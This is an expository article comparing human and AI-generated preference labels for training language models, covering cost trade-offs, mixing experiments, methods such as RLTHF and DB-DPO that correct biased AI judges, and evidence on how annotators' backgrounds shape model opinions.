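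The main human source for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, a dataset from NVIDIA whose annotators followed explicit guidelines. For summarisation, it was TL;DR, OpenAI's collection of judgments on summaries of Reddit posts. To make synthetic examples, the researchers gave a small assistant model from the Tülu 3 family a random persona and had it write either the user's side of a conversation or a Reddit-style post, followed by two candidate answers. Qwen3 32B judged the pairs. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, scored each trained model by comparing its answers to 2,048 test prompts with the answers annotators had originally chosen.

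On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off and Olmo got worse. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their starting point at every budget up to $1,000. At $13,000 they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on this task, so the budget at which human data caught up is unknown.

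On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first $100. With human data, Llama and Olmo barely improved until the $13,000 budget, and even then they scored below their best results with synthetic data. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, got worse at first and then improved.

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
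|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A simple calculation shows why cheap, biased labels might win at first and lose later. Suppose a developer wants to estimate one quantity, such as how often people prefer the longer of two answers. Human labels cost c_h each and have no bias, AI labels cost c_a each and have a bias of b, and a single label of either kind has variance s². With a budget of B dollars, the expected squared errors are

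people: s²c_h/B  AI: b² + s²c_a/B.

Buying more AI labels does not reduce the squared bias b², so human labels become the better purchase once the budget B exceeds s²(c_h − c_a)/b². With a variance s² of 0.25, a bias b of 5 percentage points and the helpfulness prices above, that threshold is about $129. A model has to learn many such quantities, and for 100 unrelated ones the threshold would be about $12,900. Halving the AI judge's bias would quadruple both amounts.

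Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness results follow this pattern, but they didn't measure the judge's bias, and other explanations also fit. The researchers suspect that one small model writing every example and one model judging them soon stop adding new information. A developer with $13,000 would have no reason to buy more than a million examples from that small model. A stronger generator or judge might raise the limit on helpfulness, but the experiment didn't test one.

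The result also depends heavily on the price of human labels. The researchers varied it between $1.00 and $1.60 and reached the same conclusions, but that range is narrow compared with the other estimates. At $0.10 per label, the 10,000 HelpSteer3 examples would have cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, and at $10 they would have cost $100,000. At the lower price, human data would have beaten synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models at a budget where both were available.

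### Who wrote the answers, and who scored them

The human and synthetic datasets contain prompts and answers from different sources, as well as judgments from different judges. The difference in answers probably matters a great deal, because the first stage of training teaches the model to imitate the chosen ones. On summarisation, a model that perfectly imitated the chosen summaries in the human data would win about 50% of the time, since it would be competing against summaries of the same kind. DPO can raise the win rate, but the human-data results at $13,000, 52% for Qwen and 59% for Llama, are not far above that. A model trained on synthetic data imitates Tülu 3's summaries instead. If those are better than the summaries in a dataset from 2020, the model can win without any advantage from AI judging.

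The helpfulness comparison has a similar problem. The researchers modelled their synthetic conversations on Anthropic's helpfulness dataset by showing the generator a sample conversation and filtering the results to match the dataset's lengths. The test prompts came from the same dataset. HelpSteer3 examples are nearly six times as long on average, so models trained on them were tested on a somewhat different task. The models also had no prior training as assistants, and a few thousand ordinary conversations may teach the basic format regardless of who or what judged them. A developer who already has a good supervised baseline may gain less from the first $100 of synthetic data.

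Lee and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of how human and AI judges compare, because both kinds of judge labelled the same kind of answers and people scored the results. In those experiments, AI labels did as well as the same number of human labels on summaries and helpful dialogue. If that holds and AI labels cost a twelfth as much, they are the better purchase for those tasks, at least judged by what evaluators like.

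Banerjee and colleagues used an AI judge for scoring. It was a different model from the one that labelled the synthetic data, but the two received similar instructions. For summaries, both prompts open with almost the same question and list coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria. The scoring prompt adds stricter rules on length and format. Models trained on synthetic labels were therefore scored on much the same criteria used to label their training data, while the people who labelled the TL;DR data had followed different instructions.

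To check the scoring judge, two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, where random choices would agree about half the time. With 50 comparisons, each of these figures is uncertain by six or seven points. The judge seems roughly as reliable as one person, but the check is too small to rule out a modest preference for the style of synthetic answers. A bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the result, because models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data.

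Paying for human judgments also does not guarantee good ones. The researchers tried a third source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. All three models scored lower on helpfulness after training on it than before. The dataset still did worse than the other sources when the researchers restricted it to four question-and-answer forums, kept one pair per post and required a clear difference in votes. Reddit users upvote jokes and comments they see early as well as useful answers, and a forum comment is a poor model for an assistant's reply. Anthropic's own helpfulness data did better than the Reddit votes but worse than HelpSteer3, even though it came from the same source as the test prompts.

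### How a small share of the money buys most of the labels

Dividing a budget between people and AI gives the two sources very unequal numbers of examples. If a fraction α of the money goes to people, then

human examples / synthetic examples = [α/(1 − α)] · (synthetic price / human price).

Banerjee and colleagues round the ratio of human to synthetic prices for helpfulness examples to 130 to 1. If 90% of the money goes to people, α/(1 − α) is 9, so the budget buys about 14 synthetic examples (130/9) for each human one. The table below applies the unrounded prices to a budget of $13,000.

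| Share of money for people | Human examples | Synthetic examples, helpfulness | Synthetic examples, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 127,000 | 67,000 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 64,000 | 34,000 |
| 98% | 9,800 | 25,000 | 13,000 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 13,000 | 6,700 |

For helpfulness, people would need 99.2% of the budget to supply half of the examples. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices, spending 90% on people and 10% on AI would have bought only about 1.3 AI labels for each human one. As AI judging gets cheaper, the same split gives people less influence over the model.

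Ordinary training counts every label equally, so each source's effect on bias depends on its share of the labels rather than its share of the budget. Suppose that people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time and an AI judge does so 65% of the time. A developer who spends 95% of the money on people gets only 13% of the helpfulness examples from them, so the pooled labels favour the longer answer 63.7% of the time. Counting each human label about seven times in training would give the two sources equal influence and lower the figure to 60%, but it would also make the model more sensitive to mistakes in individual human labels.

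### What happened when researchers mixed the sources

Banerjee and colleagues trained models on $13,000 mixtures of human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data. In nearly every case the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and in several it did worse than both. On summarisation, Llama's win rate was 52% to 56% across the splits, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic budget. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness, where one of two training runs slightly beat the best human-only result at two of the splits, but the average of the two runs did not.

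Llama did worse with the mixture than with either source alone, and a shortage of examples can't easily explain this. With 95% of the money going to people, the mixture contained 9,500 human examples, only 500 fewer than the human-only set. It also contained $650 worth of synthetic examples, more than Llama's best synthetic result had required. Each part would probably have done better by itself, so combining them seems to have done some harm. The researchers suggest that the mixture diluted whichever source was better, but dilution alone would put the result between those of the two sources. The mixed models' summaries were also unusually short, averaging 37 tokens, against 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data, though models from the small budgets, which had barely learned to summarise, may have inflated the human-data average. Training on two different styles may have produced a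 third style that the judge scored lower.

Lee and colleagues had earlier tested a mixture on summaries without a fixed budget, training one reward model on all of the human labels plus AI labels from PaLM 2 Large. Human evaluators preferred the mixed policy to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjusting for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. In direct comparisons with the human-label policy, the mixed policy won 48% of the time, or 46% after the adjustment. Adding the AI labels therefore increased the cost without measurably improving the policy.

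Neither experiment showed a gain, though their conditions differed considerably. Lee and colleagues used a separate reward model and human evaluators, and added AI labels while keeping all the human ones. Banerjee and colleagues used DPO and an AI evaluator, and most of their mixtures contained more synthetic examples than human ones. Both teams added the second source without selecting questions on which it was likely to be more accurate. Lee and colleagues proposed instead training on AI feedback first and then collecting human preferences on the improved model's answers, but they left that for later work.

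Indiscriminate pooling did little for the Skywork team either. They trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them together. The combined model averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, while the best single-dataset model averaged 69.4. Only two of the 39 datasets beat the combination, so pooling was a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which dataset was best, but the much larger quantity of data brought no gain over the best single one. In a separate test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small starting set also brought almost no improvement. Filtering the pairs with the help of targeted human labels worked much better.

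Mixing can work when the sources differ in other ways. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) simply mixed answers from the model in training with answers from other models, and this gave better results than either kind alone for both models it tested. *AIR* (2025) shows that the arrangement matters as well as the proportions. It kept the mixture at half and half, but took every chosen answer from one source and every rejected answer from the other. Performance fell substantially whichever source supplied the chosen answers. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise who had written an answer instead of what made it good. Banerjee and colleagues' pairs don't have exactly this flaw, since both answers in a pair come from the same dataset, but the result is another reason not to attribute their findings to the judges alone.

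None of these mixing experiments measured social bias. A model can win more comparisons overall while giving worse answers to questions about a particular religion or in a particular dialect, especially if the test set has few such questions. A mixture of human and AI feedback could therefore make the model fairer or less fair without raising its win rate. Checking for this would require test questions about the groups concerned and a standard for judging the answers.

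*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also makes a theoretical case for mixing sources according to a plan. In its model, a researcher has two AI predictions for every item and can buy two kinds of human help. A comparison costs 1 unit and shows which prediction is closer to the truth. A true value costs ρ units, where ρ > 1, and also shows which prediction is closer. With a budget of B, the researcher can buy n₁ true values and n₂ comparisons as long as ρn₁ + n₂ ≤ B.

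Dong and colleagues prove that without some true values, the final estimate may not approach the right answer however many comparisons the researcher buys. Comparisons are worth adding when they supply enough information for their price. The method uses a small set of fully labelled items to decide which kind of feedback to buy for which items, then weights the results to correct for that choice. It treats AI predictions as free and estimates a single statistic, such as the relationship between hedging and politeness in online requests, so its guarantees don't carry over to training a policy. But it uses the expensive labels to correct the cheap ones, whereas the experiments above pooled the two.

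## Can a few well-placed human labels correct an AI judge's errors?

Pooling human and AI labels brought little or no gain in experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues. A small number of human labels might do more if developers used them to correct the AI judge. Developers could send people the pairs that the judge probably got wrong and replace the judge's labels with theirs. Or they could have people label a random sample, then measure how far the judge's labels differ from the human ones and subtract that error from the training signal.

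### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) developed *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), a method for choosing which pairs people should check. A language model first labels every pair in the dataset, and the developers train a reward model on those labels. The reward model then scores both answers in each pair. The reward gap is the score of the answer the AI judge chose minus the score of the one it rejected. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near zero means that the reward model scored the two answers about equally. A negative gap means that it scored the rejected answer higher, even though it was trained on this label.

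The method sorts the pairs by gap and looks for two sharp bends in the resulting curve, which roughly divide it into confident, middle and doubtful regions. Some pairs at the doubtful end have negative gaps as large as the positive gaps in the confident region. The method reverses the labels of these pairs without human review, and people relabel the next most doubtful pairs.

The training set for the next round contains every human label so far, each repeated four times so that the AI labels do not outweigh them, and AI-labelled pairs from the confident end of the ranking. The method leaves out a wide band of doubtful AI labels in early rounds and a narrower one later, a step Xu and colleagues call back-off. The developers train a new reward model on this set, score all the pairs again and start another round. Each new model ranks the pairs differently, so people see new kinds of mistakes.

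Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with GPT-4o as the AI judge. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. They ran the method on a random quarter of the data, so people labeled about one in four pairs in that quarter. On the TL;DR summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs.

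The same number of human labels on randomly chosen HH-RLHF pairs raised accuracy by less than one point, about a sixteenth as much. Random checking is inefficient because most of the judge's labels are already right. If the judge errs on a quarter of the pairs, checking a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of all labels. But the choice of pairs doesn't explain the whole difference. Another experiment, with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge, removed parts of the method and measured accuracy after five rounds.

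| Version of the method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, no repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted labels alone produced almost no gain. Most of the gain appeared only when the researchers also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels. The random baseline apparently included neither step, so its poor result is weak evidence against random selection. A fairer test would have used both steps with randomly chosen labels too.

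The researchers also used the final reward models to relabel each full dataset, then trained a small Qwen model on the relabeled data with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the Qwen model's answers with those of the supervised baseline on about 4,000 test prompts. With that many prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 0.8 percentage points.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
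|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than the full set of human labels it was meant to reproduce. Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy and biased labels. The result is hard to interpret because the labels described as human were not entirely human.

### What counted as a human label

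Xu and colleagues used the human labels already in the two datasets instead of collecting new ones, and an appendix explains that they changed many of these labels first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the edited labels as correct in every experiment, including when the method "asked a person" about a doubtful pair.

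The 89.6% therefore measures agreement with a mix of human judgment and a reward model's predictions. Agreement that high with real annotators would be surprising, since people agree with each other on only 73–77% of TL;DR pairs. The original human labels match the edited ones on 75% of the HH-RLHF training pairs and 80% of the TL;DR training pairs. The AI-only baselines scored 74.7% and 78.8% on the test pairs, so by this standard the original annotators did about as well as GPT-4o.

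Editing the labels probably made the task easier, because it removed the human judgments that were hardest for a reward model to predict, and RLTHF then trained another reward model to predict the rest. RLTHF also sends annotators the doubtful pairs, where real annotators would disagree most, and it would repeat each of their noisy labels four times.

The editing may still have removed real mistakes. Training with DPO on the edited HH-RLHF labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. For TL;DR, the rates were 60.2% and 59.4%. But an AI judge scored those comparisons, and it may simply share more of the reward model's preferences. Some of the reversed labels may also have reflected minority views rather than mistakes.

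Targeting has a further weakness when the AI judge is consistently biased. Suppose the judge nearly always prefers the answer with more formatting. The reward model learns this preference from the labels and gives those pairs large positive gaps, so they fall in the confident region, where people check very few pairs. People mostly see pairs on which the judge departed from its usual preference. Xu and colleagues have users check some pairs from the confident region at the start, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset. That is at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF, enough to show that a judge has misunderstood the task but not to reveal a modest preference for formatting.

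Confident AI labels can also be wrong in large numbers. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, had Llama 3 8B label posts from three hate-speech datasets and kept the labels it gave a probability of at least 85%. Across the three datasets, 7.3%, 24.2% and 35.2% of these labels contradicted the human labels. In the worst case, 99% of the errors were posts that Llama labeled hateful and the human labels did not.

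### Measuring the judge's error on a random sample

A random sample of human labels can reveal a consistent bias in an AI judge because it includes pairs on which the judge was confident. Survey statisticians have long used random samples to correct cheap but inaccurate measurements. Machine-learning researchers call a modern form of this method prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge chooses the longer one in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People then label another 500 pairs drawn at random from the same source, and the AI judge labels those too. On the 500 pairs, the judge chooses the longer answer 70% of the time and people do so 60% of the time. The judge's figure is too high by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is

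70% − (70% − 60%) = 60%.

The 500 human labels would have given 60% by themselves. The AI labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise, which depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual pairs. Write 1 for a choice of the longer answer and 0 for the shorter. The difference between the AI label and the human label is then 0 when they agree and +1 or −1 when they don't. If they disagree on a share d of the pairs, this difference has a variance of d − 0.1², and the corrected estimate has a variance of

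(0.7 × 0.3)/10,000 + (d − 0.01)/500.

With 20% disagreement, the standard error is about 0.020, only slightly better than the 0.022 from the 500 human labels alone. With 10% disagreement, it is about 0.014, which would take almost 1,200 human labels without the AI labels. Buying more AI labels would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would lower the standard error at 20% disagreement only from 0.0200 to 0.0195.

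Above about 24% disagreement, the correction makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. This is a realistic problem, since Lee and colleagues' best prompts disagreed with people on 22–31% of pairs, depending on the task. A developer can reduce the AI labels' influence by calculating

human rate on the 500 + λ · (AI rate on the 10,000 − AI rate on the 500).

Setting λ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the AI labels. The two AI rates have the same expected value, so any fixed λ gives the right answer on average. The developer can therefore choose the λ that minimizes the variance.

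| Disagreement | Standard error, full correction | Best λ | Standard error, best λ | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.014 | 0.82 | 0.014 | 1,290 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.59 | 0.018 | 735 |
| 31% | 0.025 | 0.34 | 0.021 | 560 |

At 31% disagreement, 10,000 AI labels add about as much information as 60 human ones.

### Putting the correction into the training loss

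Training requires a correction for every kind of answer, not for a single percentage. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. Writing ℓ(pair, label) for the ordinary DPO loss, their method, DB-DPO, minimises

average over AI-labelled pairs of ℓ(pair, AI label)
− average over human-labelled pairs of w · [ℓ(pair, AI label) − ℓ(pair, human label)].

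The first line is ordinary DPO on AI labels. The second estimates and removes the distortion those labels cause in the loss, which requires the AI judge to label the human-labelled pairs as well. The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers by counting human-labelled pairs more when they resemble the AI-labelled ones. If the same model wrote both sets, w is 1.

When the judge and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it is −log σ(−m) + log σ(m), which simplifies to m, where m is the policy's margin in favour of the person's choice (the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss). The correction therefore pushes the policy toward the person's choice with the same strength however large the margin becomes, whereas the push from an ordinary DPO label fades as the policy learns it. With few human labels and long training, the policy could overfit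 those pairs.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, use the same kind of correction for image generators and express it as a change to the labels. Pairs that nobody checked keep their AI labels. A pair that a person checked gets the label

AI label + k · (human label − AI label),

where k is the total number of pairs divided by the number that people checked. If people check a quarter of the pairs, k is 4. Where the AI label is 0 and the human label is 1, the new label is 4. Simply replacing the AI label would give 1, which corrects that pair but leaves similar mistakes in the pairs that nobody checked. The larger number compensates for about three such mistakes elsewhere, which is why this method can remove a consistent bias when simple mixing can't.

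Pham and colleagues used vision-language models as judges and came close to the results of full human supervision with a quarter of the human labels. Their method assumes that the AI judge did not train on the human labels that the developer uses to correct it. A judge that had memorised those labels would appear more accurate on the human-labelled pairs than on the rest, so the correction would be too small.

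RLTHF also gives human labels extra weight, but it collects them where it expects errors. Using such labels in this correction as if they were a random sample would overstate the judge's error. In Shubeli and colleagues' study, Llama was wrong on 39.7% of the posts selected because a second model disagreed with it, but on only 25.5% of those selected at random. A developer can combine targeting with correction by giving doubtful pairs a higher but known chance of selection, then dividing each pair's weight by its chance of selection. Every pair needs some chance of selection, because the correction can't account for a type of error that people have no chance to see.

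### What the error bound says

Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy available to it. Under their stronger assumptions, the loss is at most of the order of

(1/βε) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights w)].

Here N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, and ν is the rate at which the two kinds of label disagree. The number v measures how complex the set of possible policies is, and β is the DPO setting that controls drift from the baseline. Under weaker assumptions, the first two terms shrink more slowly because they involve fourth roots instead of square roots.

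The second term depends on ν/n, so halving the disagreement rate helps as much as doubling the number of human labels. When the weights are known exactly, the whole bound shrinks to zero as both kinds of label accumulate, even if the AI judge remains biased. However, the bound is too large to predict the size of the error. It grows as ε shrinks, and ε is the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any answer, which is minuscule for answers of even a few sentences.

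### Tests with deliberately biased judges

To test the method, Xia and colleagues built a known bias into each of three AI judges. The judge of film-review sentiment chose the first review whenever the two scores were close. The judge of summaries chose the longer one if it was at least five words longer. The dialogue judge favoured answers to which its own model assigned a clearly higher probability. The judges agreed with the target labels on only 63–67% of pairs.

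The target labels came from models rather than people. A sentiment model labeled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the summaries and dialogue. In the main experiments, 20% of the training pairs had target labels. For each task, the model that supplied the target labels also judged the results in the table below.

| Task | Bias built into the judge | Win rate, plain mixing | Win rate, corrected | Win rate, all target labels |
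|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Self-preference | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered 55% of what plain mixing had lost on film reviews, 29% on summaries and 35% on dialogue. The corrected models also had higher win rates when judged by GPT-6 Luna, which had supplied no labels, by 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue. Each dialogue win rate has a 1.9-point margin of error, and the margins don't account for differences between training runs, so the dialogue gain is less certain than the others.

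The film-review result may also be the least relevant to bias. The two answers in each AI-labelled pair were independent samples from the same model, so their order was random. A preference for the first answer therefore makes some labels random without favouring any type of answer. With the length and self-preference biases, which do favour particular types of answer, the correction recovered only about a third of the loss.

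The summary experiment also varied the share of pairs with target labels. Using target labels on 10% of pairs to correct the AI labels gave a win rate of 73.4%, while simply mixing in target labels on 30% gave 72.5%. When GPT-6 Luna judged the same two models, the win rates were 72.5% and 72.9%. On this task, correction did about as well as mixing in three times as many target labels.

A companion method, DIPO, does not use the Bradley–Terry formula. It directly estimates the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the baseline's, subtracts the AI judge's measured error from that estimate and trains the policy to raise the result. DIPO improved the summary win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku was the evaluator, but not when GPT-6 Luna was (67.7% before and 67.0% after). A version called DIPO+ adds a term based on target labels alone and reached 75.8% with Haiku and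 72.2% with GPT-6 Luna. Part of that gain may come from the added term also halving the effective penalty for drifting from the baseline.

### Calibrating a panel of judges

Human labels can also correct several AI judges at once. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this for ranking chat models. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges, which compared every pair of answers in both orders. DIAL first separates each judge's position bias from its scores for the chat models. As in the simple model described earlier, a judge's log-odds are the difference between its scores for two chat models, plus or minus a position bias, depending on the order. DIAL then extracts the consensus in the judges' scores and calibrates it with human comparisons.

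The simplest calibration assumes that human scores equal the AI judges' consensus multiplied by one unknown number. With 20 chat models, a developer then has to estimate one number from human comparisons instead of 19 (only differences between the 20 scores matter). With n human comparisons, random error adds about 19/(2n) to the expected prediction loss when the ranking uses human data alone, but only 1/(2n) when it uses the consensus. Using the consensus also adds a fixed loss, Δ, if human scores don't fit the assumption. The consensus is the better choice when Δ is below 9/n, which is 0.09 for 100 human comparisons and 0.003 for 3,000. A developer should therefore rely less on the AI judges as human labels accumulate.

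DIAL can make this adjustment automatically. It fits the human and AI comparisons together and chooses how much weight to give the AI data by estimating how well each option would predict human comparisons left out of the fit. On Chatbot Arena, a public collection of people's votes between chat models, the AI judges were most useful when human data was scarce. With fewer than 800 human comparisons, human data alone sometimes could not produce finite scores, which can happen when a chat model has won or lost every comparison. With the same amount of human data, DIAL's rankings agreed well with the held-out human ranking. When Cai and colleagues limited the AI data to 2,000 judgments, the version with a fixed consensus barely improved as human comparisons accumulated, while the adaptive version kept improving.

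A fixed consensus also can't correct a bias that all the judges share, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. If all 21 judges overrate a chat model that writes long answers, that model keeps its rank. The adaptive version can change that rank because it uses human comparisons to change the consensus.

### How many human labels are enough?

Shubeli and colleagues measured this for hate-speech detection. They trained BERT, a small language model that is cheap to run, on one hate-speech dataset and adapted it to another, in all six combinations of three datasets. To adapt it, they first trained it on the labels Llama was confident about, then added human labels in batches of 200, which replaced Llama's labels wherever both existed. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a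 randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Labels used for adaptation | 200 human labels | 1,000 human labels | 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only, chosen at random | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| AI plus human, chosen at random | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| AI plus human, chosen where Llama was least certain | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.905 |

Llama averaged 0.874, and the classifier trained only on Llama's labels averaged 0.861. Between 200 and 800 human labels, depending on the datasets, were enough for the combined approach to beat the best option that used no new human labels.

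AI labels added 0.100 to the score when there were 200 human labels, but only 0.008 when there were 2,000. Which posts people labelled made less difference. At 200 labels, the average scores of the five selection rules were within 0.01 of each other. Selecting posts on which the classifier and Llama disagreed found many more of Llama's mistakes, but at 2,000 labels its average advantage over random selection was under 0.01. Targeting did help on both transfers to the HateXplain dataset, where labelling the posts Llama was least certain about reduced the number of human labels needed from 1,200 to 800 in one case and from 1,600 to 800 in the other.

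The benefit also depends on the AI judge. OLMo-1B, a much weaker model than Llama, got 41% of its confident labels wrong, compared with 22% for Llama. Adding OLMo-1B's labels to 200 human labels improved the score by 0.032, but adding them to 2,000 human labels made no difference.

### Correction towards whom?

Human labels can also make a model worse on data labelled differently. Shubeli and colleagues took their HatEval labels from that dataset's training portion. On posts from the same portion, the adapted classifier beat Llama. On the official test set, it scored 0.657 and 0.683 after 2,000 labels, while Llama scored 0.763. Certain hashtags and terms appear with the hateful label at different rates in the two portions, and the classifier probably learned patterns that did not hold in the test set.

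Which of Llama's labels count as errors depends on the dataset's rules. In the researchers' version of HateXplain, a post counts as not hateful if its annotators reached no majority. Llama may have called some of those posts hateful for the same reasons as one of the annotators. Correcting Llama's labels therefore teaches the classifier both the annotators' judgment and the dataset's rule for resolving disagreement.

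Statistical correction has the same limit. In the example above, people chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the AI judge chose it 70% of the time. If the answers were equally good, the right figure would be 50%, so correcting the judge to match people would only halve its bias, from 20 points to 10. If the judge had chosen the longer answer 52% of the time, correction would increase its bias from 2 points to 10. Some AI judges are closer to the target than people are before any correction, as GPT models were in Amin and colleagues' toxicity study.

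A correction can also use labels from experts or fact-checkers, since nothing in the method requires ordinary annotators. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, for example, most of the target labels came from another AI model. Because a correction needs relatively few labels, a developer can afford to spend more on each one. At $10 per label, 500 careful expert judgments would cost $5,000.

However, 500 labels are too few to check many topics or groups separately. If they cover 20 topics evenly, each topic has 25 labels. At 20% disagreement, the estimate of the AI judge's error on any one topic has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 10-point bias on a topic such as medical questions would be hard to tell from chance. Cai and colleagues likewise found that calibrating their judges to pooled human opinion failed for some subgroups.

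## How much do judgments depend on who the annotators are?

Correcting an AI judge with human labels moves its judgments towards those of the people who supplied the labels, and in early RLHF those people were few. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 annotators for Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless answers, which contains 169,352 comparisons, or almost 1,500 per person on average. Coyne reports that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's annotators for agreement with its researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Outsiders now know less about who does this work, because the makers of major models almost stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025).

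### Whose opinions did the early models match?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that feedback training can shift a model's opinions. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, then compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. They scored each match by how far probability would have to move along the scale of options to turn the model's answers into the group's, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the greatest possible mismatch. On a four-point scale, a model that always picks the second option scores 0.67 against a group that always picks the first.

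The models trained on human feedback shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups.

| Group | davinci (text prediction only) | text-davinci-003 (trained on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, and its match with conservatives fell the most. Its answers tended to reflect only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave answers approving of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%, although real groups are divided. The political lean also varied by topic, and text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers on religion.

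This comparison doesn't show that the annotators caused the shift. The example answers and instructions that developers used to tune the models could also have contributed, and reward models can inherit values from pretraining regardless of who labels the data. To find out how much annotators matter, researchers need to compare different people's judgments directly.

### What large rating studies found

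Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The sample includes groups matched to the UK and US censuses, but everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole leans white, Western and educated. At £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, participants' pay came to roughly £15,750, or 23p per rated answer, before any recruitment or staff costs.

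The models' ranking changed with who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly. Some of it may also reflect what people chose to discuss. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and one model, Zephyr, did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation.

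Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer who asks a panel of people to pick a model for everyone. They drew panels from the census-matched samples, took the model each panel rated highest, and measured how well the wider population liked it. Panels of 10 or 20 people picked a poorly liked model more often than panels of 100. In the US sample, panels of 100 men picked models that the population liked less than those picked by panels of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white people appeared to pick models that the population as a whole liked slightly more but that people who were not white liked less, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the white panels.

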